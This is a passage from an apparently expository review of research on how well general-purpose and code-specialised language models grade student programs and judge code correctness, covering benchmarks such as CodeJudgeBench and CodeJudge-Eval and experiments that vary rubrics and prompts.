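The first three models in the table were below the human floor on both exams. On the computer-vision exam, the team also applied the fairer test described earlier, which takes the two graders separately. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still better than a human grader, by 0.54 and 0.37 marks respectively. GPT-5.5 was not statistically distinguishable from a human grader, and Claude Opus 5 was worse by 1.13 marks.

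A model therefore doesn't have to be specialised for code to grade as well as a person. But these results don't show that reading comprehension is what matters, because the strongest closed models are very good at both reading and programming. Closed models don't always grade well, either. Ten of the 17 open-weight models beat GPT-5.4 on the computer-vision exam, including Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 2024 model. GPT-5.4 was 4.45 marks too harsh on that exam, so its error, too, was mostly in the overall level of its marks.

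### What else differs between the two groups

Six of the seven code-specialised models come from Qwen, and the seventh, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, can't by itself represent every other company. A strength or weakness in how Qwen trains its coding models would therefore look like an effect of code specialisation in general.

The study also lacks the general-purpose parents of the three Qwen2.5-Coder models, because its only general-purpose Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters. No two models in the study differ only in their extra code training.

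The groups also differ in architecture. Four of the seven code-specialised models use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token, compared with only two of the ten general-purpose models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite has 16 billion parameters but uses just 2.4 billion for each token, so its poor result on the machine-learning exam may be due more to the small number of parameters in use than to its training.

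Both exams come from one university and consist of machine-learning notebooks, which are quite unlike the short C programs in CodEv. The results also come from a single neutral prompt, and a harsher prompt changed the models' ranking again. Still, the team has released the anonymised exams, the marks and the grading software, so another group could add the three missing parent models with fairly little effort.

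### How far general-purpose models differ from one another

Jukiewicz tested only general-purpose models, and his results show how much grading varies among them. The 6,081 answers came from an introductory programming course for cognitive-science students, which set nine tests a year over four years. He told each model to work out its own solution, compare it with the student's, and grade the student's answer as correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). The models also had to ignore any programming concept that the course hadn't yet covered.

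The average grade ranged from 0.290 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.608 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with 0.726 for the teachers. Claude 3.5 Haiku thus gave the same class more than twice as many points as GPT-4.1 nano, although both are general-purpose models. Grades differed by a statistically significant amount in 146 of the 153 possible pairs of models.

Models from the same company sometimes graded very differently. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed 59% of the answers, while its ordinary chat model failed 32%. GPT-4o mini gave half marks to 51% of the answers and GPT-4.1 nano to only 4%, although both are small OpenAI models and had the same instructions. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from three different companies, gave nearly the same average grade, between 0.41 and 0.43.

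Those three models also agreed closely with the majority verdict of all 18 models, with intraclass correlations of 0.87 to 0.89. Their agreement with the teachers was only 0.38 to 0.39. Jukiewicz suggests that tired or lenient teachers may explain part of the difference, but he warns that models can share the same mistakes, so the majority verdict isn't necessarily right.

The link between leniency and agreement with the teachers holds across the 18 models, not just for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The correlation between a model's average grade and its agreement with the teachers is about 0.89, calculated from his tables. This is partly because the version of the intraclass correlation he used penalises a model for marking consistently lower than the teachers. Ranking the models by agreement with these teachers therefore largely ranks them by leniency, and a code-specialised model added to the list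 could have finished near the top or the bottom just because of how leniently it marked.

### Other studies of student code

Direct comparisons outside KAUST are scarce. Apart from Sahu and Borikar's test of written feedback, the nearest is *AI-based automated grading of source code of introductory programming assignments*, which covers 27 problems with about 140 submissions each and 210 marking criteria. It compares nine models that it calls language models for code. The code-specialised Codestral, with 22 billion parameters, reached 86% accuracy. Further training on graded examples didn't improve that figure, but it raised the accuracy of smaller models such as Phi-3B by 10 to 15%.

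Phi-3 is a family of small general-purpose models from Microsoft, so the nine models probably include both kinds. But Codestral is about seven times as large as a 3-billion-parameter model, and its size could explain its advantage even if code training made no difference. The accuracy figure is also hard to compare with KAUST's errors in marks. If students met most of the criteria, a grader could be accurate by marking nearly every criterion as met.

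Other studies with several models left out code-specialised ones. *Benchmarking AI Models for Grading CS Assignments Across Multiple Domains* (Horváth, Tomaščík and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on coursework from a Slovak university, including 3,322 graded submissions in C and 712 in Java. The Qwen model kept to the required format and came closest to the human marks on object-oriented features of the Java projects. Llama often failed to follow its instructions and tried to finish the student's program, even when it only had to return a number. It also tended to give full credit to incomplete solutions. Adding Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have provided a nearly matched pair of general-purpose and code-specialised models.

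Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Student Code Evaluation*, asked four general-purpose models to mark 350 C assignments, seven from each of 50 students. The marks typically differed from the teacher's by about 1.5 points out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given one example of a marked assignment, came closest, with an average difference of 1.17 points. These figures exclude many failed attempts. Llama 3 never returned a numerical grade, and GPT-4o's reply lacked a usable grade and comment 65% of the time.

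That result for GPT-4o is puzzling, because Horváth and colleagues found that it followed their grading prompts throughout. But when they gave it only the assignment and the student's work, it returned a number just 22% of the time. GPT-4o can therefore follow grading instructions reliably in one set-up and fail in another, so it is risky to assume that general-purpose models always have good reading comprehension.

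## Judging code whose correctness is already known

Student exams make it hard to separate a model's understanding from its harshness. In some benchmarks, researchers avoid most of this problem by running every program on a set of tests, labelling it correct or incorrect, and then having a model judge it without running it. The labels don't depend on any teacher's leniency, and in pairwise judging the model's own harshness hardly matters either.

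### What tests settle and what they leave out

Human ratings of code can be very noisy. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of them. In one, nine computer-science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. Their agreement was only 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In another, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Only 8.5% of the messages got the same score from all six for how well they described the change. When a model disagrees with labels like these, it is hard to tell whether the model is wrong.

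Tests are cleaner, but they have faults too. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked the tests in the CoderEval benchmark before using it. The benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests for 59 of the 460 problems. An empty function passed for another 9, and a function that only returned nothing or a fixed value such as zero passed for 18 more. They dropped all of these, leaving 374 problems.

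Tests also can't give partial credit. Student A's and student B's programs from the first section are both incorrect, so a benchmark of pairs would never compare them. Such a benchmark also has no rubric and no marks for readability. It tests whether a model understands the task and can work out what the code does, but not whether it applies marking criteria or sets marks at the level a human would. If general-purpose models are better at following a rubric, these benchmarks won't show it.

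The incorrect programs mostly come from language models, often strong ones, and their bugs tend to be subtler than a beginner's.

### How CodeJudgeBench works

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. In it, 26 models judged 5,352 pairs across three tasks. The pairs are based on programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025.

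In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge sees a problem and two programs, one that passes every test and one that fails at least one. In code repair (2,409 pairs), the judge also sees a broken program with its error message, and chooses between two attempts to fix it. In test generation (840 pairs), the judge sees the problem and compares two test cases instead of programs. Each test case has an input and a proposed output, and one of the outputs is wrong.

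For the sum-of-factors problem, the two test cases might be 12 with the output 16, and 15 with the output 24. The second is wrong because it includes 15 itself, and the correct sum is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To see this, the judge has to notice the words "leaving out the integer itself" and do the sum. Test generation therefore comes closer than anything else in the benchmark to testing reading comprehension, although it also takes calculation.

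Most models were prompted to write their own solution first, compare the two candidates with it, and pick one, with no ties allowed. Models trained specifically as judges used their own prompts. Every judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and guessing scores 50%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three task scores, so the 840 test-generation pairs count as much as the 2,409 repair pairs.

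A judge's accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the programs. On CodeJudgeBench, twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 62% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On an older benchmark, whose programs came from the weaker GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a nearly perfect judge. A model that scores 65% on CodeJudgeBench would therefore not necessarily misjudge a third of the programs written by a class of beginners.

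### Four models from one parent

The KAUST study had no two models that differed only in their extra code training. CodeJudgeBench comes closer, because its judges include R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general-purpose reasoning model, and three models that other teams made by training it further in different ways. DeepSeek had made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Qwen2.5-14B on chains of thought from its own much larger model, R1.

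| Model | Further training | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 64.15 | 69.03 | 60.95 | 64.71 |
| DeepCoder-14B | code | 65.93 | 68.47 | 63.51 | 65.97 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | mathematics, then code | 72.90 | 74.16 | 74.76 | 73.94 |
| RM-R1-14B | judging | 65.48 | 67.79 | 55.95 | 63.07 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation shows which of these gaps are meaningful. If every pair counts as one independent observation, the standard error of a model's average is

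$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{3}\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{n_t}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$

where $p_t$ is the accuracy on task t and $n_t$ is the number of pairs. For the difference between two models it is about 1 point. Many pairs share a problem, which makes the real uncertainty larger, while the fact that all the models judged the same pairs makes it smaller.

By this measure, DeepCoder's lead of 1.3 points over its parent could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the strongest judges got them right. DeepCoder beat its parent by 3 to 5 points in each task on the easy pairs, but did no better overall on the hard ones. If beginners' bugs are mostly easy to spot, code training might help a little more in marking their work than it does on average.

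AceReason's lead of 9.2 points is far too large to be due to chance. Nvidia trained it by reinforcement learning, first only on mathematics problems and then only on coding problems. Its biggest gain, nearly 14 points, was in test generation, where there are no programs to compare. It gained 9 points in code generation and 5 in repair. So the training probably improved its ability to work out what answer a problem calls for at least as much as its ability to read code.

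CodeJudgeBench doesn't show whether mathematics training caused AceReason's improvement, because it has no score for the model after the mathematics stage and before the code stage. DeepCoder trained on code alone and barely improved, which could suggest that the mathematics helped. But the two models come from different teams that used different data and methods, and AceReason's code training may have been better.

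RM-R1 was trained to write its own criteria for each comparison and then judge by them, but it only matched its parent model on the two tasks with programs and scored 5 points lower in test generation. The 32-billion-parameter version did worse still, scoring 62.60% against 67.70% for its own parent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data for training judges contain too little code and mostly reflect people's general preferences between answers.

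Neither model with extra code training was a worse judge than its parent, which counts against the idea that specialising in code damages judgement. But their extra training was a fairly short course of problem-solving on top of a finished reasoning model. Qwen2.5-Coder's code training was far longer and mostly came before it was trained to follow instructions, so its effects could be quite different.

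### Picking the best of five

The four models rank differently on a harder version of the test. For each problem, a model wrote five programs, at least one correct and at least one not. The judge compared the correct programs with the incorrect ones and got credit only if it chose the correct program every time. If one program is correct and four are not, a judge that independently gets each comparison right 80% of the time gets credit only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

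| Model | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.15 | 52.17 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 21.54 | 49.43 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 29.85 | 61.10 |
| RM-R1-14B | 32.31 | 52.63 |

DeepCoder now scored below its parent on both sets of programs. With only a few hundred problems in each set, gaps of 3 to 5 points could be chance, but there is no sign here that its code training helped. RM-R1, which had the lowest average in the main test, was the best of the four on Gemini's programs. It had also done well on Gemini's programs in the main test, scoring 63% to DeepCoder's 56%.

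AceReason still beat its parent, but did worse than one would expect. It scored within half a point of the general-purpose Qwen3-14B on code-generation pairs. In the best-of-five test, Qwen3-14B led by 7 points on Gemini's programs and 4 on Claude's.

Jiang and colleagues think the reason is that AceReason's choice often depends on which program comes first. In the main test, a pair earns half credit if the judge's choice changes with the order. A judge that is right in both orders on 70% of pairs and changes its choice on 6% would therefore score 73%, and so would one that is right in both orders on 60% and changes its choice on 26%. In the best-of-five test, a single pair on which the choice changes makes the judge fail the whole problem. Across the benchmark, swapping the order changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points.

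Each judge also scored the two programs in a code-generation pair separately, from 1 to 5, the way teachers mark work. About half the pairs tied. Among the rest, the correct program got the higher score 60% of the time with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 62% with DeepCoder and 77% with AceReason, the same order as in the main test.

A model that can pick the correct program from a pair may still score programs poorly one at a time. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B picked the correct program 67% of the time when it saw both. When it scored them separately, it gave the incorrect program the higher score in 31% of pairs and the correct one in only 21%.

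### Reasoning counts for more than the code label

The nine non-reasoning judges scored between 52.9% and 59.1%. The seventeen reasoning models all scored higher, between 62.6% and 82.1%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 57.20%, while Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reasoning model a quarter of its size, scored 65.60%.

One comparison largely rules out age as an explanation for this, even though most of the reasoning models are newer. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B appeared within a few months of each other, and both descend from Qwen2.5-32B. The first got extra training on code and the second on chains of thought.

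| Model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.87 | 61.25 | 51.49 | 57.20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.05 | 69.63 | 66.43 | 67.70 |

The reasoning model led by about 8 points on each of the tasks with programs and by 15 in test generation, where Qwen2.5-Coder was barely better than chance. The prompt told Qwen2.5-Coder to write a solution and an analysis before choosing, so the gap wasn't due to it having to answer at once.

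The benchmark doesn't include Qwen2.5-32B, the model Qwen2.5-Coder came from, so these figures don't show whether code training produced a better or a worse judge. Among the judges that don't reason at length, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Qwen2.5-Coder, at 59.12%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 54.80%, and two judge-tuned models with 70 billion parameters scored about 56%.

AceCodeRM shows that training on data about code and judging achieves little without reasoning. It was trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs to score each program directly, with no written analysis. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 55.30% and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 52.92%.

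This only partly supports the claim about reading comprehension. The test-generation results suggest that understanding what a problem requires matters a great deal, but this ability doesn't divide general-purpose models from code-specialised ones. AceReason, whose last stage of training was entirely on code, beat the general-purpose Qwen3-32B in test generation by 7 points with less than half the parameters.

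### Newer judges

All of these judges are old by late 2026. The version of *CodeJudgeBench* that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented at a conference in July still covers 26 judges and uses Qwen3-8B as its example of a small reasoning model that beats much larger ones. Its main addition is tests with changed variable names and misleading comments, and these changes also sway the judges.

A more recent experiment examined how harshly models judge correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Mahmud in which twelve current models, both commercial and open-weight, reviewed matched correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

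These models therefore had little trouble finding bugs, at least in Verilog. They differed mainly in how often they rejected working code. Researchers can see this harshness because they already know which programs are correct, though knowing this doesn't remove its effect when a model judges programs one at a time. On a student exam, a model that rejects half the correct answers might simply look strict.

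### Earlier tests of small judges

Two earlier studies included several code-specialised models, though none of them could reason at length. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,860 programs that 16 language models wrote for 457 programming problems. In the easy version, the judge had to classify each program as correct, failing to compile, or compiling but having some other error. The hard version had nine options, which separated wrong answers, crashes, running too slowly, and combinations of these.

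Accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge that always picked the most common class would score 81% on the easy version. The team therefore preferred macro F1, which scores a judge on each class and averages the results, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | | | |
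| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.80 | 9.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7 | 14.51 | 3.51 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 11.81 | 7.69 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 4.55 | 1.76 |
| **Code-specialised** | | | |
| CodeLlama | 7 | 21.15 | 3.13 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 7 | 13.03 | 3.37 |
| CodeGemma | 7 | 10.39 | 3.17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 | 7.28 | 1.97 |
| **Random guessing** | | 25.65 | 10.75 |

All eight models did worse than random guessing on both the easy and hard versions, so comparing the two groups' averages doesn't mean much. The general-purpose models averaged 12.7 on the easy version and 5.5 on the hard one, while the code-specialised models averaged 13.0 and 2.9. Some models seem not to have judged the programs at all. Mistral Nemo's accuracy on the easy version was 9.62%, almost exactly the 9.57% that a judge would get by calling every program correct.

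Comparisons within model families are also inconclusive. Gemma 2 beat CodeGemma and Qwen2 beat CodeQwen1.5, but CodeLlama beat Llama 3.1 in the easy version and lost to it in the hard one. In each pair, the general-purpose model was also a generation newer. Size made a much clearer difference. In the easy version, Qwen2 scored 8.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 35.3 with 72 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 50.8.

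Crupi and colleagues tested six code-specialised models, three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama, against OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions, some by people and some by the models themselves. The team measured agreement with the tests by Cohen's kappa:

$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the test results, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

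GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge overall, but its kappa was only 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python. On Java it accepted 72% of the correct functions and half of the incorrect ones. With the same prompt, the largest DeepSeek Coder (33 billion parameters) scored 0.15 on Java, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.16. The largest CodeLlama (34 billion) scored 0.10, but a simpler prompt raised this to 0.21, equal to GPT-4 Turbo's best. The smaller models scored close to zero.

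OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models, but they are almost certainly much larger than the others. The study had no general-purpose models of around 33 billion parameters, so it can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size.

How often a model gave no verdict is a better sign of trouble with instructions. The largest DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama models gave none in 10% to 15% of cases, and the OpenAI models in less than 1%. When asked for three ratings of a code summary instead of one verdict on a function, the DeepSeek Coder models gave no usable answer more than half the time. This fits the idea that code-specialised models are worse at following grading instructions, but CodeLlama is just as specialised and failed on fewer than 4% of the summaries.

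Crupi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo rejected correct Java functions more often when people had written them, which matters for student work. It rejected 47% of the 184 human-written functions, all of which were correct, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected 72% of the human-written functions. The team suggests that human code looks less natural to a language model than machine-written code does.

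They then checked whether the correct verdicts reflected any understanding. They took 332 functions that both OpenAI models had correctly accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a bug and one with a harmless change such as a renamed variable. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but some of this apparent skill at finding bugs was a tendency to reject code, because they rejected many of the harmless versions too. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the harmless Java versions and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about half.

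### Does skill at writing code carry over?

CodeJudge-Eval found only a weak link between how well a model writes programs and how well it judges them, though that link is the usual argument for a code-specialised grader. DeepSeek-Coder had done about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on two standard tests of writing code, but as a judge it scored 7.3 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 18.7. Programs for easy problems were also no easier to judge. GPT-4o scored 38.9 on introductory problems and 47.5 on competition problems.

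Zhao and colleagues also looked at problems that a model could solve itself. GPT-4o solved 120 problems but judged other models' solutions correctly on only 31 of them. The figures were 107 and 36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 119 and 7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These counts probably exaggerate the gap between solving and judging, because each problem has about four programs. If a model had to judge all four correctly, one that judged 80% of programs correctly would succeed on only 41% of problems.

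DeepCoder, with only 14 billion parameters, writes contest programs about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, but it judges them hardly better than the model it was trained from. However, AceReason, which was also trained to solve problems, became a much better judge, so the two skills aren't independent.

Learning to judge code may also help a model write it. In *Critique-Coder*, researchers replaced 20% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with exercises in judging whether a solution is correct. The resulting models wrote better code than models trained on the usual data alone.

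Two further experiments tested only how well models write code, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) compared small models that run on a laptop, either alone or in a pipeline where one model writes a program, the computer runs it, and a model tries to fix any errors. On HumanEval, the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters solved 81.5% of the problems alone, while the best pipeline of general-purpose models solved 59.9%.

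But the lead shrank to 2 points, 69.2% against 67.2%, on a second set of 427 Python problems. The general-purpose models were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They did not include a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so part of the difference could come from the models' makers or sizes rather than the code training.

One of McAndrews's side results is closer to judging. He had each model revise programs it had already written correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder broke 14% of its programs, and Llama 3.2 broke 43%. Leaving a program alone requires some sense that it works, so this could mean Qwen2.5-Coder is the better judge. It could also mean that a model that programs better is more likely to write a second correct version.

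In the other experiment, the general-purpose model did better. Lee, Cho and Choi (2025), in *MapCoder-Lite*, split the work on contest problems between four agents, which respectively recall a suitable algorithm, plan, write the program and debug it. They ran the system with Qwen2.5-7B and with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a matched pair that the grading studies lack.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-7B: solved | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: solved | Qwen2.5-7B: format failures | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: format failures |
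|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCodeEval (106 problems) | 13.21% | 8.49% | 29 | 44 |
| APPS (150 problems) | 6.00% | 2.49% | 30 | 66 |
| CodeContests (165 problems) | 6.06% | 5.45% | 59 | 77 |

The two models' results differ by only a few problems. On xCodeEval, 13.21% is 14 problems and 8.49% is 9. Using the code-specialised model in just one role reduced the number of problems solved by one to three, even when that role was writing the program.

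The format failures are stronger evidence. The agents had to pass their results to one another in a prescribed layout, and the code-specialised model broke that layout more often on all three problem sets. This agrees with the published instruction-following scores, where Qwen2.5-Coder was 13 points behind its parent at this size. McAndrews's problems need only a single short function, so they hardly test instruction-following. Grading is more like the MapCoder-Lite tasks, because the prompt includes a rubric and requires a set layout for marks and reasons.

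Lee and colleagues then trained both models for each role. The general-purpose model rose to 28.30% on xCodeEval (30 problems) and the code-specialised model to 18.87% (20 problems). They conclude that the code-specialised model lacks the contextual reasoning and adaptability that the roles require.

But the comparison may have favoured the general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, because the training examples for planning and writing programs included its own work, corrected after feedback from a stronger model. Models generally learn their own style more easily than another model's, which could explain some of Qwen2.5-7B's lead after training. A fairer test would draw the examples from both models or from neither.

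## Experiments that change what the grader reads

If reading limits a grader, changing only the text around a student's code should change the grades. Researchers have tried this by adding a rubric or a harsh instruction, removing parts of the prompt, and having a model describe the program before grading it.

If Tseng and colleagues are right, general-purpose models should make better use of the text they are given than code-specialised ones. A change in grades alone doesn't show this, because a rubric contains facts that no grader could guess, such as how many marks to deduct for a missing line, and even a perfect reader would grade better with one. Testing the prediction requires making the same change to the text for both kinds of model, and among the studies below only the KAUST one did.

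### General and question-specific rubrics

Pathak and colleagues, who argue for question-specific rubrics, compared them with general ones on 230 Java programs. Eighty came from an exam in object-oriented programming, where students completed seven methods worth 35 marks. The other 150 came from a practice website and covered 25 problems on data structures and algorithms. Each problem had three correct programs, one that gave wrong answers, one that ran too slowly and one that didn't compile. Two final-year students agreed on the marks for every program.

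The question-specific rubrics divide a problem into steps, and each step earns full marks or none. For a program that checks whether two words are anagrams, the rubric lists three methods: counting the letters in one table, counting them in two tables, or sorting both words and comparing them. A student who sorts gets 2 marks for the sorting and 2 for the comparison. The general rubric is a scale from 0 to 4 that applies to any code, and the team rescaled those scores to match the human scale.

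The table shows how closely each approach agreed with the human marks. For kappa, the team first sorted the marks into five bands.

| Grader | Exam: correlation | Exam: kappa | Algorithm problems: correlation | Algorithm problems: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.717 | 0.433 | 0.423 | 0.406 |
| General rubric | 0.904 | 0.512 | 0.562 | 0.156 |
| Question-specific rubric | 0.900 | 0.545 | 0.825 | 0.646 |

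The last two rows use the same voting grader. The first row uses a different method, which gives a piece of code either full marks or none, so part of its disadvantage comes from the method rather than the missing rubric.

The specific rubric made almost no difference on the exam but a very large one on the algorithm problems. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the exam answers tended to resemble the model solution, which the grader also had. Algorithm problems have many more possible solutions, so one model solution is less useful for grading them.

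But on the algorithm problems, the grader with the specific rubric first had GPT-4o work out which of the listed approaches the student had taken. The general rubric lists no approaches, so the grader that used it presumably had no such step, and some of the improvement could come from this extra analysis of the code.

The human graders had also used the specific rubrics. A grader given only a scale from 0 to 4 can't know that sorting the words is worth exactly half the marks. Much of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the humans' marking scheme, which doesn't require unusually good reading comprehension.

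Giving the model the rubric one point at a time also changes the marks. On the exam, a grader that got the whole rubric at once gave about 3 marks out of 35 more than the humans on average. A grader that got one rubric point at a time, and had to answer yes or no, gave 11.5 marks fewer, even though its prompt included the instruction to "be liberal with the quality of the code and the marking". Its correlation with the human marks was 0.742, against 0.912 for the whole rubric. Pathak and colleagues think a model that sees a single criterion tends not to give the mark unless the code meets that criterion completely.

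### A Linux exam with and without its rubric

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues ran a simpler comparison by having the same models grade the same answers with and without the instructors' rubric. The answers came from second-year computer-engineering students in Spain, who had 90 minutes to write commands for bash, the usual Linux command line. The exam had 16 questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 marks each, and the dataset contains 1,200 answers. Three instructors independently marked all of them with this rubric, which they had refined over several terms. It lists accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each.

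Four strong general-purpose models then graded the answers twice, using a different prompt each time. Both prompts included course materials, the question, the student's answer and the maximum mark, and the second also included the rubric. The table gives the intraclass correlation with the instructors' marks and the mean absolute error in marks per question.

| Model | Correlation, no rubric | Correlation, rubric | MAE, no rubric | MAE, rubric |
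|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.165 | 0.124 |
| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.184 | 0.132 |

The team concludes that the rubric matters more than the choice of provider. The table supports this by a small margin. Adding the rubric raised the correlation by 0.058 on average, while the gap between the best and worst model was 0.050 without the rubric and 0.044 with it. But every model with the rubric did better than every model without it, on both measures.

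All four models were among the strongest available, so the gap between providers is small. The 17 open-weight models in the KAUST study differed far more from one another, and for a school choosing among those, a good rubric may not make up for a poor model. The study compared having a rubric with not having one, so it doesn't show how much a well-written rubric improves on a mediocre one.

The rubric made all four models less harsh. They gave 0.057 to 0.093 marks too few per question without it, and 0.014 to 0.051 too few with it. This can't fully explain the improvement in the intraclass correlation, because the version the team used ignores a constant difference in harshness. The models also got better at telling good answers from bad ones, or at least at giving each mistake the deduction the instructors would give.

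It is unclear whether the first prompt included a correct answer. According to the method description, only the rubric prompt did, but both prompts as printed include one. If the description is right, the improvement comes from the rubric and the correct answer together. The rubric prompt also had an extra sentence telling the model to compare the student's answer with the correct solution.

The instructors differed from one another by only 0.028 marks per question. Even with the rubric, the best model's error was more than three times as large.

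### Taking parts out of the prompt

Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution, the guidelines and the breakdown of marks from the KAUST prompt, one at a time. For Gemini Flash-Lite on the computer-vision exam, only removing the reference solution made much difference. Without it, the model went from 1.78 marks too harsh to 3.30 too generous, and its error rose from 3.34 to 4.13. Removing the guidelines or the breakdown changed the error by at most 0.12 marks.

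The rubric stayed in the prompt throughout, and the breakdown largely overlaps with it. The team never tested the model with both removed, so we can't conclude that it hardly needs the marking criteria.

They also removed the reference solution for three code-specialised models, and did the same on the machine-learning exam.

| Exam and model | MAE with solution | MAE without | Bias with solution | Bias without |
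|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision exam** | | | | |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 4.13 | −1.78 | +3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.68 | 4.29 | −4.84 | +2.16 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 | 3.60 | −2.70 | +1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 3.12 | −7.35 | −1.56 |
| **Machine-learning exam** | | | | |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 7.53 | 12.46 | +5.98 | +12.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.88 | 7.51 | +3.77 | +5.57 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.12 | 11.96 | +10.44 | +11.53 |
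| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.57 | 4.73 | −0.21 | +1.20 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's errors fell sharply on the computer-vision exam but not on the machine-learning exam, so the results seem contradictory when judged by errors alone. Habibullah and colleagues conclude that the model's tendency to expect students' answers to match the solution too closely doesn't carry over from one exam to the other.

The bias columns show that every model marked more generously without the solution, by 4 to 7 marks on the computer-vision exam and by 1 to 6 on the machine-learning exam. Whether this helped seems to have depended on the model's original bias. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had been 7.35 marks too harsh on the computer-vision exam, so marking more generously brought it much closer to the graders. On the machine-learning exam its bias was already almost zero, so there was almost nothing to correct.

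A reference solution makes a model harsher, perhaps because the model treats harmless differences from the solution as mistakes, or perhaps because it notices missing pieces that it would otherwise overlook. On the machine-learning exam, Flash-Lite's error grew by nearly 5 marks when the solution was removed, which fits the second explanation better.

When the guidelines were removed, the error of the three code-specialised models fell by 0.43, 0.87 and 1.63 marks, while Flash-Lite's didn't change. This seems to support Tseng and colleagues. But removing the guidelines also made all four models less harsh, and the code-specialised ones had been the harshest, so their improvement may not mean that they cope badly with extra instructions. The team didn't repeat the removal with any general-purpose open-weight model, so the only comparison is with a closed model from a different company.

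The team removed the breakdown for both general-purpose and code-specialised open-weight models. On the computer-vision exam, this changed the error by no more than 0.3 marks for seven of the eight models that graded the whole class, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's error rose by 0.85. The models still had the rubric, so this is weak evidence about either kind.

Adding text to the prompt sometimes helped more. With two examples per question, graded by one of the best Gemini models, Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell from 4.50 to 3.34 on the computer-vision exam and from 11.12 to 5.84 on the machine-learning exam. On the machine-learning exam, Qwen's bias towards generous grading fell from 10.44 marks to 4.56, so much of the improvement came from the examples showing how strictly to mark.

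On the computer-vision exam, however, letting Flash-Lite reason at length about the same text helped more than any change to the text, cutting its error from 3.34 marks to 2.05.

### Forbidding partial credit

The largest change in the KAUST study came from a few words at the start of the prompt. The team described the model as a harsh teaching assistant instead of a strict but fair one, and added two rules. The first was to "award the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or different from the rubric. The second was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

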